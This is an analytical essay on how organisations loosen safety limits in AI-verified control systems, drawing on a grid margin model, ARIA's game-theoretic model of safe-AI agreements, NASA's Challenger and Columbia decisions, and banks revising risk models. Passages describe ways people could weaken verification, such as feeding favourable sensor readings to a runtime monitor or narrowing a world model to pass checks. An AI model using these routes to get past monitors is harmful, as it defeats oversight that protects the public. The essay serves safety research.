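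The gap between society's best margin and the company's preferred margin stays the same when the AI improves, but the money at stake doubles. If a regulator held the company to society's best margin, the company would lose about £11 million a year before the improvement and about £22 million afterwards, compared with its preferred margin. It could therefore justify spending twice as much on lawyers, lobbyists and engineers to argue for a looser limit. If the regulator left the limit at 9.2 points, the company would lose £27 million a year.

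The regulator would do far more harm by granting the company's request than by refusing any change. Compared with the new optimum of 7.8 points, keeping the margin at 9.2 would cost society about £1.5 million a year, while cutting it to the 0.4 points the company wants would cost about £280 million a year. The ratio would change with other numbers, but whenever outsiders bear most of the loss, a regulator in doubt should lean towards refusing.

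The company could also reach 0.4 points without any change in the value of capacity. If several quiet years led it to halve its estimate of the risk, it would cut its margin by the same amount, though those years may be very weak evidence. It would then believe the yearly risk was still 8 per cent, when it had actually risen to 16.

The model is crude. Real margins don't reduce risk along an exponential curve, and nobody knows the curve for a real grid at the low risks that matter most. A company may also care about blackouts for reasons other than money. But the main result depends only on two assumptions, that the company bears a small part of the loss and that margin reduces its revenue, and both are plausible for large infrastructure.

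### Where safety improvements go

Better AI could make the grid safer as well as making capacity more valuable. Suppose a new controller halves the true chance of an outage at every level of margin. The company again cuts its margin from 1.8 points to 0.4, using the whole safety improvement to increase output, and this time the risk returns to exactly 8 per cent.

David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, calls this pattern the "law of stretched systems" and credits the idea to Larry Hirschhorn. Under this law, people run every system at its capacity and use any improvement to work harder or faster instead of keeping it as slack. A hospital that gets a faster scanner books more patients, and a grid company with a better dispatcher loads its lines more heavily.

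Woods's related theory of graceful extensibility explains why this is dangerous. According to *Expect the Unexpected*, which applies the theory to robots, every part of a system has a finite capacity to adapt, and a surprise can use it up. An organisation that pursues efficiency in normal times will therefore have less of that capacity left for events its models did not include. If a verified grid faces an event outside its world model, only spare capacity helps.

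The law is based on observations of particular workplaces and isn't quantitative, so a regulator cannot use it to predict how much of an improvement will remain as added safety. The margin model suggests that this depends on the kind of improvement. If a faster backup controller made each point of margin twice as effective, so that *p*(*m*) = 0.2e<sup>−*m*</sup>, the company would cut its margin only from 1.8 points to 1.6, and the risk would fall from 8 per cent to 4. The company would keep this improvement as safety because each point of margin would reduce risk more for the same money.

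Economists have studied a similar effect among drivers, known as risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American safety standards for cars had not reduced road deaths overall. In his account, drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully, so pedestrian deaths and additional accidents offset the lives saved inside cars. In a later study of taxis in Munich, observers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers without them, and the two groups had about as many accidents.

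The evidence against a full offset is stronger, at least for seat belts. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. The record is mixed probably because drivers respond to safety features they can feel. A driver notices better brakes within a minute, but a seat belt makes no difference until there is a crash.

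Companies may offset more of a safety gain than drivers do by taking extra risks. A driver has only a vague sense of the risk and will be in any accident that results. A grid company has analysts to calculate how much spare capacity a new controller has created, and a blackout mostly affects its customers. So the failure to find risk compensation among drivers who wear seat belts is only weak evidence that operators won't take more risks.

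Other people may also change their behaviour around a safer system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, in which case the earlier safety record no longer applies. On a grid, large customers might cut back on their emergency generators if the operator advertised a proved limit on blackouts. The chance of a blackout would stay the same, but each one would do more harm.

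People arguably need some room to adapt. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a study of patients moving between care settings, uses a model by Richard Cook and Jens Rasmussen in which staff work within limits set by economics, workload and acceptable performance. It found that nurses often work at the edge of acceptable performance and need some flexibility with the rules, and it warns that overregulation can lead to more violations. Similarly, if a grid limit is far tighter than the evidence supports, engineers could start overriding it routinely. This is a reason to revise limits when the evidence changes, but not because capacity has become more valuable to the company.

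### ARIA's two-player model

An operator that resists this pressure may still face a competitor that doesn't. In an appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), Dalrymple uses a game-theoretic model to study when rivals would agree to keep formal guarantees. The players in the model are the main developers of frontier AI, or their governments, so applying it to power companies takes some care.

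Two players each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI. If both choose the same, each has an even chance of winning the race. If only one chooses the safe design, that player wins 5 per cent of the time. Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6 per cent chance. An accident leaves both players with nothing. If there is no accident, winning with mainstream AI is worth 1 and losing to it is worth 0.1. Losing to a safe design is nearly as good as winning with one, because its makers would share the benefits.

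The value of winning with a safe design depends on how much the restrictions cost. ARIA assumes that they last for *T* years, during which safe designs earn a fraction α<sub>0</sub> of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that, AI is safe to release in full. With a yearly discount factor γ, the overall share of value retained is

$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T.$$

For its hoped-for outcome, ARIA takes *T* as 10 years, α<sub>0</sub> as 16.9 per cent and a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, which was then the American central bank's interest rate. Safe designs then retain about 66 per cent of the value overall, and most of that arrives after the restrictions end. Each player's expected payoffs are:

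| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. The outcome is stable if both players choose the safe option or both choose the mainstream one. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both defect, although both would be better off cooperating. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws the same distinction for AI races. In a deadlock, the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

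With ARIA's other numbers fixed, the game is a deadlock when α is below about 0.28, a prisoner's dilemma between 0.28 and about 0.51, and a stag hunt above that. In 2024, ARIA thought that people expected 30 years of restrictions with safe designs earning 3 per cent, which gives an α of 0.23 and therefore a deadlock. It hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, which gives an α of 0.54, slightly above the threshold for a stag hunt.

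With a ten-year wait, an agreement made at the start would formally survive even as unconstrained AI became more valuable. If α<sub>0</sub> fell to zero, α would be 0.59 and the game would still be a stag hunt. But each player also has to trust the other. At the payoffs in the table, a player should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that the other will do so too. That threshold would rise to 66 per cent if α<sub>0</sub> fell to 5 per cent, and to 70 per cent if it fell to zero. The agreement would therefore become more fragile well before defection became the better choice against a cooperating rival.

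Other changes would break the agreement outright. With α<sub>0</sub> at 16.9 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the players come to expect restrictions lasting longer than about 17 years, or come to believe that mainstream AI has less than about a 34 per cent chance of an accident. ARIA plotted the payoffs against this probability at a lower discount rate and also found a prisoner's dilemma when the probability was low. So a long period without accidents could undo the agreement, even if the restrictions had prevented accidents.

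The discount rate also matters a lot. At 10 per cent a year, which is not unusual for a company weighing an investment, α falls to 0.49 and the game is already a prisoner's dilemma. ARIA chose its rate to represent large flows of capital. A government might use a lower rate, and a company under pressure to show results this year would use a higher one.

A more basic difference from ARIA's case is that a power grid will need its safety limits for as long as it runs, whereas ARIA's players give up revenue for ten years and then collect the full value of AI. With no end date, α equals α<sub>0</sub>, and safe designs have to earn about 51 per cent of the unconstrained value every year to keep the game a stag hunt. If the players put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent, the requirement rises to 91 per cent. The 5 per cent in ARIA's theory of change therefore doesn't indicate what a grid operator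 would accept.

ARIA's model also assumes that an accident ruins both players, so each has a strong reason to avoid one. The grid company in the margin model bears only a fortieth of the loss, which makes defection more tempting than in ARIA's game. An agreement between competing companies would not fix this, because all of them might prefer looser limits at their customers' expense.

### What pushes the other way

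On many grids, the pressure to loosen limits comes from power producers, who would profit from it, while the grid operator that sets the limits has little financial reason to relax them. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that producers have an incentive to adopt controllers that earn more, whereas grid operators have a duty to keep supply reliable and so take a cautious, worst-case approach to connecting new equipment. But it may not be feasible for the grid operator to check every new controller, and manufacturers may refuse to reveal how theirs work. The operator would then have to rely heavily on certificates that the manufacturers supply.

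Customers can push for strict guarantees. Ammann argues that the value of a proof depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and that people will leave useful AI systems unused if they don't trust them. A company that sells verified control therefore risks losing customers if it weakens its product. Customer pressure works best where people have a choice, as they might between two fleets of self-driving taxis, but households can rarely choose which company runs the wires to their street. Customers also tend to see the certificate and not the terms behind it, so they may keep trusting a guarantee after the operator has loosened it. A large buyer, such as a hospital group or a data-centre company, could write the terms into its contract and require notice of any change.

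Reputation makes an outage more expensive for the operator. In the margin model, if reputational damage raised the company's loss from £50 million to £500 million, its best margin would rise from 1.8 points to 6.4 and the yearly risk would fall to 0.8 per cent. Success can strengthen this effect, because a profitable company has more future business to lose. The strongest reason to doubt that success must lead to loosening is that the best margin depends only on the ratio of *L* to *c*. If AI doubled both the company's loss from an outage and the value of each point of capacity, the margin would not change.

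However, the people who choose the margin may not expect to be there for the outage. At a yearly risk of 8 per cent, a manager who stays for four years has a 72 per cent chance of seeing no major outage. The higher revenue arrives every year and may count towards the manager's bonus.

Insurance could make the operator pay for the risk of an outage every year, whether or not one happens. If the company had to insure £1 billion of other people's losses, and the insurer set the premium by the true risk at each level of margin, the company's best margin would be 7.9 points, not far from society's. A premium that ignored the margin would instead encourage the company to reduce it. If an insurer covered £40 million of the company's own £50 million loss for a fixed fee, the company would have only £10 million at stake and would keep no margin.

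An insurer would have to check the world model as well as the certificate, and raise the premium if the operator narrowed a range in the model without good evidence. But insurers have little data on rare blackouts and would probably disagree about how much to charge for such a change, so an operator could choose the insurer least concerned about it. The operator would also insure only against losses it might have to pay for, which depend on liability law.

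## How do organisations come to accept breaches of their own limits?

The grid company in the margin model knows how much risk it is taking. In practice, engineers and managers often relax a limit while believing the system is as safe as before. The best-documented example is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals, and had formally accepted the damage.

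### From no damage to acceptable damage

Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing every joint, the second as a backup. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA's rules also required the joint to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after one failure there.

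Thiokol had predicted that the joint would close as the pressure rose, but in a 1977 pressure test it opened, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that making no change would be "unacceptable". NASA fitted thicker shims and larger rings but kept the joint, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
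|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests confirmed that the second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the joint as a single point of failure |
| March 1983 | No new finding | Waived the fail-safe rule, a week before the next launch |
| February 1984 | Two joints showed erosion after one flight | Accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
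| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Called the risk acceptable |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights |

Two officials told the commission that NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that the sixth shuttle flight could go ahead, although Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work unless manufacturing tolerances combined badly. That belief was not recorded in the waiver or in NASA's list of critical items.

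The 1984 decision replaced a limit of no erosion with a numerical one. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later told the commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". He was comparing the worst erosion yet seen in the joints between the cases, 0.053 inches, with another test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Both margins assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, and gas flowed past it for longer and removed nearly twice the calculated maximum.

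NASA's safety check had probably made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks. NASA raised the pressure of this test from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch to make it more reliable, but the higher pressure left more holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The joints between the cases had shown damage on one of the first nine flights, and they showed it on more than half of the flights after the change.

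Mulloy had the authority both to impose the launch constraint and to waive it. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any flight readiness briefing, and the senior managers who approved launches did not know about them. Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, although Thiokol was still looking for a solution. Mulloy testified that this entry was a mistake. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had proposed the closure, said he did so because he was asked to.

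### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 degrees, and gas had blown past several of them. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal too slowly, and in a teleconference that evening the company recommended against launching below 53 degrees.

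The Presidential Commission took testimony from most of the people involved. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change NASA's reasons for flying. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. During the break, a senior vice-president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation.

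Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, its managers instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. An operator would reverse the burden of proof in the same way if it let a verifier approve plans by default when a check timed out.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred on warm days too. When the undamaged flights are included, all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300.

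### Following rules that had shifted

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* how an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. She calls this process the normalization of deviance, and revisits her explanation in *System Effects*. Other writers have since applied the idea to people's growing trust in AI agents.

In Vaughan's account, the first accepted breach sets a precedent. If nothing bad follows, people judge the next breach against that precedent instead of the original standard. The O-ring evidence made this easy. After a flight with damage, the next few would have little or none, so engineers thought they had understood and fixed the problem. The cold launch of January 1985 looked like a freak event. Once damage became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving as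 predicted.

Vaughan began by looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes studying the three most controversial apparent violations and finding that people had acted "completely in accordance with NASA rules". Following procedure also reassured them that they had done everything possible for safety.

This finding does not cover every step. NASA processed the 1983 waiver outside the formal board for changing requirements, although members of the board signed it. Managers also broke a NASA rule by not reporting launch constraints to a higher level. But the central decisions, to accept some erosion and then more, went through the proper reviews. A regulator that looked only for broken rules would have missed most of the problem.

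The launch schedule made these decisions harder to reverse. NASA declared the shuttle operational after four flights, then flew four missions in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. Its funding from Congress depended partly on meeting deadlines. The schedule left no time for a thorough study of problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan does not think that managers knowingly put the schedule ahead of lives, because NASA always halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

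Senior reviewers could not easily correct the engineers' judgement because they relied on the engineers' analysis, as regulators often rely on a company's. After the cold launch of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to one level of review, which included a warning that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The top-level review received a single page that did not mention temperature.

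In 1988, William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described a related process they called fine-tuning. Repeated success persuades people that their safety margins are larger than necessary, so they trim the margins to save money or do more, until something breaks. Fine-tuning is a deliberate choice to reduce a margin, whereas normalization changes how people interpret a warning. A grid operator would be fine-tuning if it narrowed its surge range after a thousand quiet days, and normalizing deviance if it came to regard small overloads as routine because the first few had done no damage.

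### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. As with the O-rings, the original design had not allowed for this damage, and NASA had come to accept it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's record of past anomalies to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger departures from the design. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visual evidence. NASA engineers classed foam strikes as "in-family" (within their experience) and treated the damage as a maintenance issue. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status than similar earlier ones. They postponed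 the deadline for corrective action twice, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

NASA made many reforms after Challenger, but some were incomplete and others did not last. The Presidential Commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to Vaughan, NASA set up the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still depended on money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and a growing record of safe flights made the cuts seem reasonable.

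The Columbia accident is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it looks. She worked as a researcher and writer on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, so the board did not reach her conclusion independently. The board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers left before Challenger, so NASA can apparently normalize a problem with or without internal dissent.

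### Drift towards the boundary

NASA's decisions passed through formal reviews, but Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how an organisation can approach danger without anyone deciding to accept it. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: the company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

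Within this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push to cut costs, and staff try to reduce their effort. Both pressures move the work away from the economic and workload boundaries, and so towards the boundary of unsafe operation.

People may not notice a margin shrinking slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grid's margin moves up or down at random by 0.05 percentage points a week, and that cost pressure also removes 0.01 points a week. An engineer comparing one week with the next would see mostly noise. After ten years, the random movements would typically have shifted the margin by about one point in either direction, but cost pressure would have removed about five.

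Extra layers of protection can hide an organisation's movement towards its limits, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen therefore expects the layers to decay when cost pressure dominates. He traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, docking and schedules, made by people who could not see how their choices combined. On a verified grid, the backup controller could likewise stop working without anyone noticing until it was needed.

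Rasmussen doubts that wider margins alone are a lasting solution, because people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns can counter cost pressure, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary explicit and visible, and to let people learn to work near it. A formal specification is unusually good at making the boundary explicit and visible, but it does not stop an operator under cost pressure from moving it.

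### What a clean record proves

Every safe return of the shuttle seemed to justify the previous decision to fly. If each flight has the same independent chance *q* of disaster, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound on *q*:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was compatible with a failure rate as high as 11.7 per cent, or more than one flight in nine. NASA completed 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which put the upper bound for those flights at 3.4 per cent, or about one in 30.

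Infrastructure usually needs far lower failure rates. To claim a rate of one failure in a million years with 95 per cent confidence, an operator would need about three million failure-free system-years, such as a thousand identical grids running for 3,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. The grids would also have to stay the same throughout. A record collected with lines loaded to 90 per cent of their rating is weak evidence of the risk at 95 per cent, so an operator that loosens a limit loses part of the evidence it used to justify the change.

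A clean record is still some evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks the loss rate for shuttles is equally likely to be one in 25 flights or one in 1,000. After 24 safe flights, she should reduce her probability for the higher rate from 50 per cent to 28 per cent, which is far too high to justify relaxing a safety limit.

Engineers can learn much more from near misses than from the absence of disasters. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown without a disaster, but seven flights had damaged joints, and these were enough to reveal the effect of cold. Similarly, a grid operator should count how often lines came close to their limits, and under what conditions, instead of relying on the number of days without a blackout.

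### Defeated machine guards

Factory workers often bypass safety devices knowingly, without any formal review. An industrial machine may have a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard door, and a worker can bridge the switch or remove the guard. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues investigated the practice for Germany's accident insurers, who had no reliable estimate of how common it was (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006).

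A study of metalworking companies in 2004 and 2005 found that people defeated about 37 per cent of protective devices, either temporarily or permanently, according to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). The questionnaire, published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, asked respondents what percentage of devices they thought had been defeated. The figure therefore appears to summarise expert estimates, which could be well above or below what inspectors would have found.

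DGUV's research institute ran another survey between late 2019 and summer 2022, this time across all industries. It recruited safety specialists through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, and DGUV counted 839 participants. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that people had tampered with the safety devices on more than a quarter of machines, that this caused an estimated 10,000 injuries a year, and that managers mostly tolerated it.

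The lower figure does not show that bypassing has declined, because the later survey counted machines instead of protective devices and covered more industries. Specialists worried about tampering may also have been more likely to answer, but even if both surveys overstated the problem by a factor of two, bypassing would still be common.

Workers usually defeat a machine's guard because it gets in the way of necessary work. According to KANBrief, many machines have no safe mode for setting up, making adjustments or finding faults, and the problem is widespread in newer machines as well as old ones. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise blames most tampering on flaws in the design of the machine's protection. A guard that makes cleaning or troubleshooting impossible gives workers a strong incentive to defeat it. Production pressure presumably adds to this incentive,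 since a machine brings in no money while it is stopped.

A verified grid's specification should cover maintenance, faults and restarts from the beginning. Otherwise engineers will need an override for this work, and may leave it on longer than the work requires.

### Telling drift from learning

Theories of drift are persuasive partly because we already know the outcomes. Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared flying with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a player knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff saw a series of minor problems that each seemed acceptable at the time. Every shuttle mission produced many anomalies, and the engineers did not know which ones investigators would later trace back through the files.

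Researchers also tend to choose organisations that have had disasters. Suppose nine in ten of these had relaxed a safety limit in the previous decade. This would be evidence that relaxing limits is risky only if the proportion were lower among organisations without disasters, and nobody seems to have collected those figures. Vaughan acknowledges a version of this problem when she notes that Columbia drew attention away from the mistakes NASA had avoided through its reforms after Challenger. The German surveys did not start from a disaster, so they are better evidence that bypassing is common, but they do not measure how often drift leads to disaster.

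Rasmussen's model is also hard to refute. He says that work will "very likely" migrate towards the boundary, but does not say how fast. If an organisation operates safely for thirty years, a supporter of the theory can say that it has not drifted far enough yet.

The hardest problem is that drift and learning can look the same to people inside the organisation. When NASA accepted O-ring erosion in 1984, it had a calculation, a laboratory test and a stated margin. A grid company would offer much the same kind of evidence for a justified increase in its line ratings.

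One way to tell whether an organisation is learning from breaches or just accepting them is to see how it responds when a prediction fails. NASA's limit on O-ring erosion in the space shuttle's boosters depended on the claim that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but in 1985 NASA found erosion of 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint. It blamed a weak leak test on that joint, strengthened the test, and kept relying on the same kind of analysis for the joints between the booster cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, pointed out that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other. NASA's explanation had some test data behind it and could have been correct, but an organisation that was learning would have stopped relying on the analysis until it had checked that explanation.

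An operator can make drift easier to recognise by stating in advance what would change its mind. If it narrows the range for sudden surges from 100 megawatts to 50, it could commit to restoring the old range after any surge above 50. If a surge of 60 megawatts then led it to propose a limit of 70 instead, a regulator would have good reason to suspect drift.

### What a formal specification changes

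A formal specification would have made some of NASA's changes harder to miss, because a verifier applies the written limit, whereas people can reinterpret a word like "acceptable" without changing the text. If the specification had ruled out any erosion of the O-rings, the second shuttle flight would have violated it, and NASA could have continued only by editing the text or granting an exception. Setting the later limit of 0.090 inches would have required another edit, recorded with a date and an author. The 0.171 inches of erosion found in 1985 would have contradicted the world model, and a well-designed system would have withdrawn every certificate that relied on that model until somebody changed it.

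NASA also put many of its decisions on paper, including the reclassification and the 1983 waiver, but the records did not prevent the accident. Some were inconsistent. The Presidential Commission found documents that still described the joint as having a backup long after NASA had officially decided otherwise. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that NASA had restored the joint's backup status, which is not what the commission had found. Version control would prevent such confusion, but it would not make a busy reviewer read the changes or give anyone the power to refuse them. Mulloy knew what the launch constraint required, and he was the person who could waive it.

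## What happened when banks could revise the models behind their limits?

Banking is a close parallel to a verified controller because bank regulators set numerical limits whose meaning depends on models that the banks build themselves. A bank that exceeds a limit can sometimes get back under it by changing the model that measures its risk, without the kind of waiver that NASA's managers needed to exceed theirs.

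The limits concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. A committee of supervisors in Basel agrees international standards, which require capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, plus some buffers. A £100 loan with a weight of 50 per cent counts as £50. In the first standards, in 1988, regulators fixed the weights, at 100 per cent for nearly every loan to a company. The committee later let banks use their own models, with a supervisor's approval, for trading from 1996 and for lending from 2007. If a bank's model produces a lower estimate of risk, the bank can do more business with the same capital.

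### A limit with a model inside it

The usual measure of trading risk is value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A one-day VaR of $95 million at 95 per cent confidence means that, according to the model, the portfolio will lose more than that on at most one trading day in 20. A simple way to calculate VaR is to work out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, and find the loss they would have exceeded on only 25 of them.

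Suppose a bank sets a VaR limit of *L*. Staying within it means that

$$\text{VaR}_M \le L, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \Pr\nolimits_M[\text{loss} > L] \le 0.05.$$

The limit has the same form as a guarantee on a power grid. The specification is that the loss stays below *L*, the tolerance is 5 per cent, and both are relative to a model *M*. Analysts choose how much history to use and how to represent products that rarely trade, and each choice changes *M*. The limit also does not restrict how large the loss may be on the one day in twenty when the tolerance allows it to exceed *L*.

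### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London branch also traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. It traded so many of them that other traders called the man responsible the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its account of what happened in 2013, two months after the bank published its own review.

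In mid-January 2012, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days. Senior executives approved a temporary limit of $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the office was finishing a new VaR model, which it had begun the year before because its staff thought the old one overstated risk. When the bank switched models at the end of January, the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were the same.

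Over the first quarter, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net amount of debt its contracts covered. Other measures still gave warnings, and the office breached its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager dismissed that result as "garbage", but the portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

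The new VaR model also contained mistakes. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts from the bank's review that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying figures by hand from one to the next, and that an error in one formula lowered the VaR. The formula divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so every change looked half as large. A rise from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, for example, counted as a change of 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5. The bank could not tell how much of the fall in VaR came from this error. It withdrew the model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, up from the $67 million it had published in April.

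On a verified grid, the same sequence would begin when a dispatcher's schedules failed the check. The operator would briefly relax the specification, then adopt a world model that allowed only for smaller surges. Under that model, the schedules would meet the original specification with margin to spare, so the operator could restore it and use the margin to load its lines more heavily. At JPMorgan, keeping both the old model and the old limit would have forced the office to shrink its positions or openly request a permanently higher limit while its losses were still small.

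An internal group reviewed the new model and approved it after limited testing. The bank told its main federal regulator about both the breach and the coming fall in VaR, and the regulator did not challenge the change. The office could also give a plausible reason for the change, since banks do sometimes overstate their risk.

The traders weakened a second safeguard by valuing their positions at favourable prices, which hid part of the losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. A grid operator that supplied its own sensor readings could mislead a runtime monitor in a similar way.

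JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes the remedies. The board asked for more systematic reports on model approvals, the setting of major risk limits and responses to breaches. A board committee would also have to agree before the bank hired or fired its chief risk officer. The board cut the chief executive's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. JPMorgan still earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012, so it could absorb the loss far more easily than a town could absorb a long blackout.

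### Banks' estimates and their incentives

One scandal is weak evidence of how banks normally behave. Economists have tested this more widely by comparing banks' estimates with later defaults, with other banks' estimates for the same loans, and with actual trading losses.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where banks could start using their own credit models to calculate capital requirements in 2007. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. Behn and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often than loans under the traditional one, yet had lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest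 on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier.

A shortfall of one percentage point in the estimated default probability can cut the capital a bank must hold against a loan by a third. Suppose a bank makes a €1 million company loan with a maturity of two and a half years, and expects to lose 45 per cent if the borrower defaults. The standard Basel formula requires about €84,000 of capital if the estimated default probability is 1.5 per cent a year, but only about €56,000 if it is 0.5 per cent.

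In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the chance that the borrower will default. Comparing their estimates for the same loan removes most differences in what they are lending against. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The pattern remained after they allowed for fixed differences between banks, so constant optimism at some banks doesn't fully explain it. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where outsiders would find the estimates harder to dispute. In their 2014 working paper, they estimated that average default probability differed by up to one percentage point between banks' portfolios.

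Trading models are easier to check, because a bank's actual losses can be compared with its VaR. An accurate model at 99 per cent confidence should produce two or three violations, or days when losses exceed VaR, in a year of 250 trading days. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, violations rose substantially in the following quarter. A 2014 draft by Begley and colleagues reported that violations tripled when equity capital fell by one standard deviation. They tested whether the incentive to save capital was the cause by using a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting jumps, and the results supported a causal link. Underreporting was especially frequent when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

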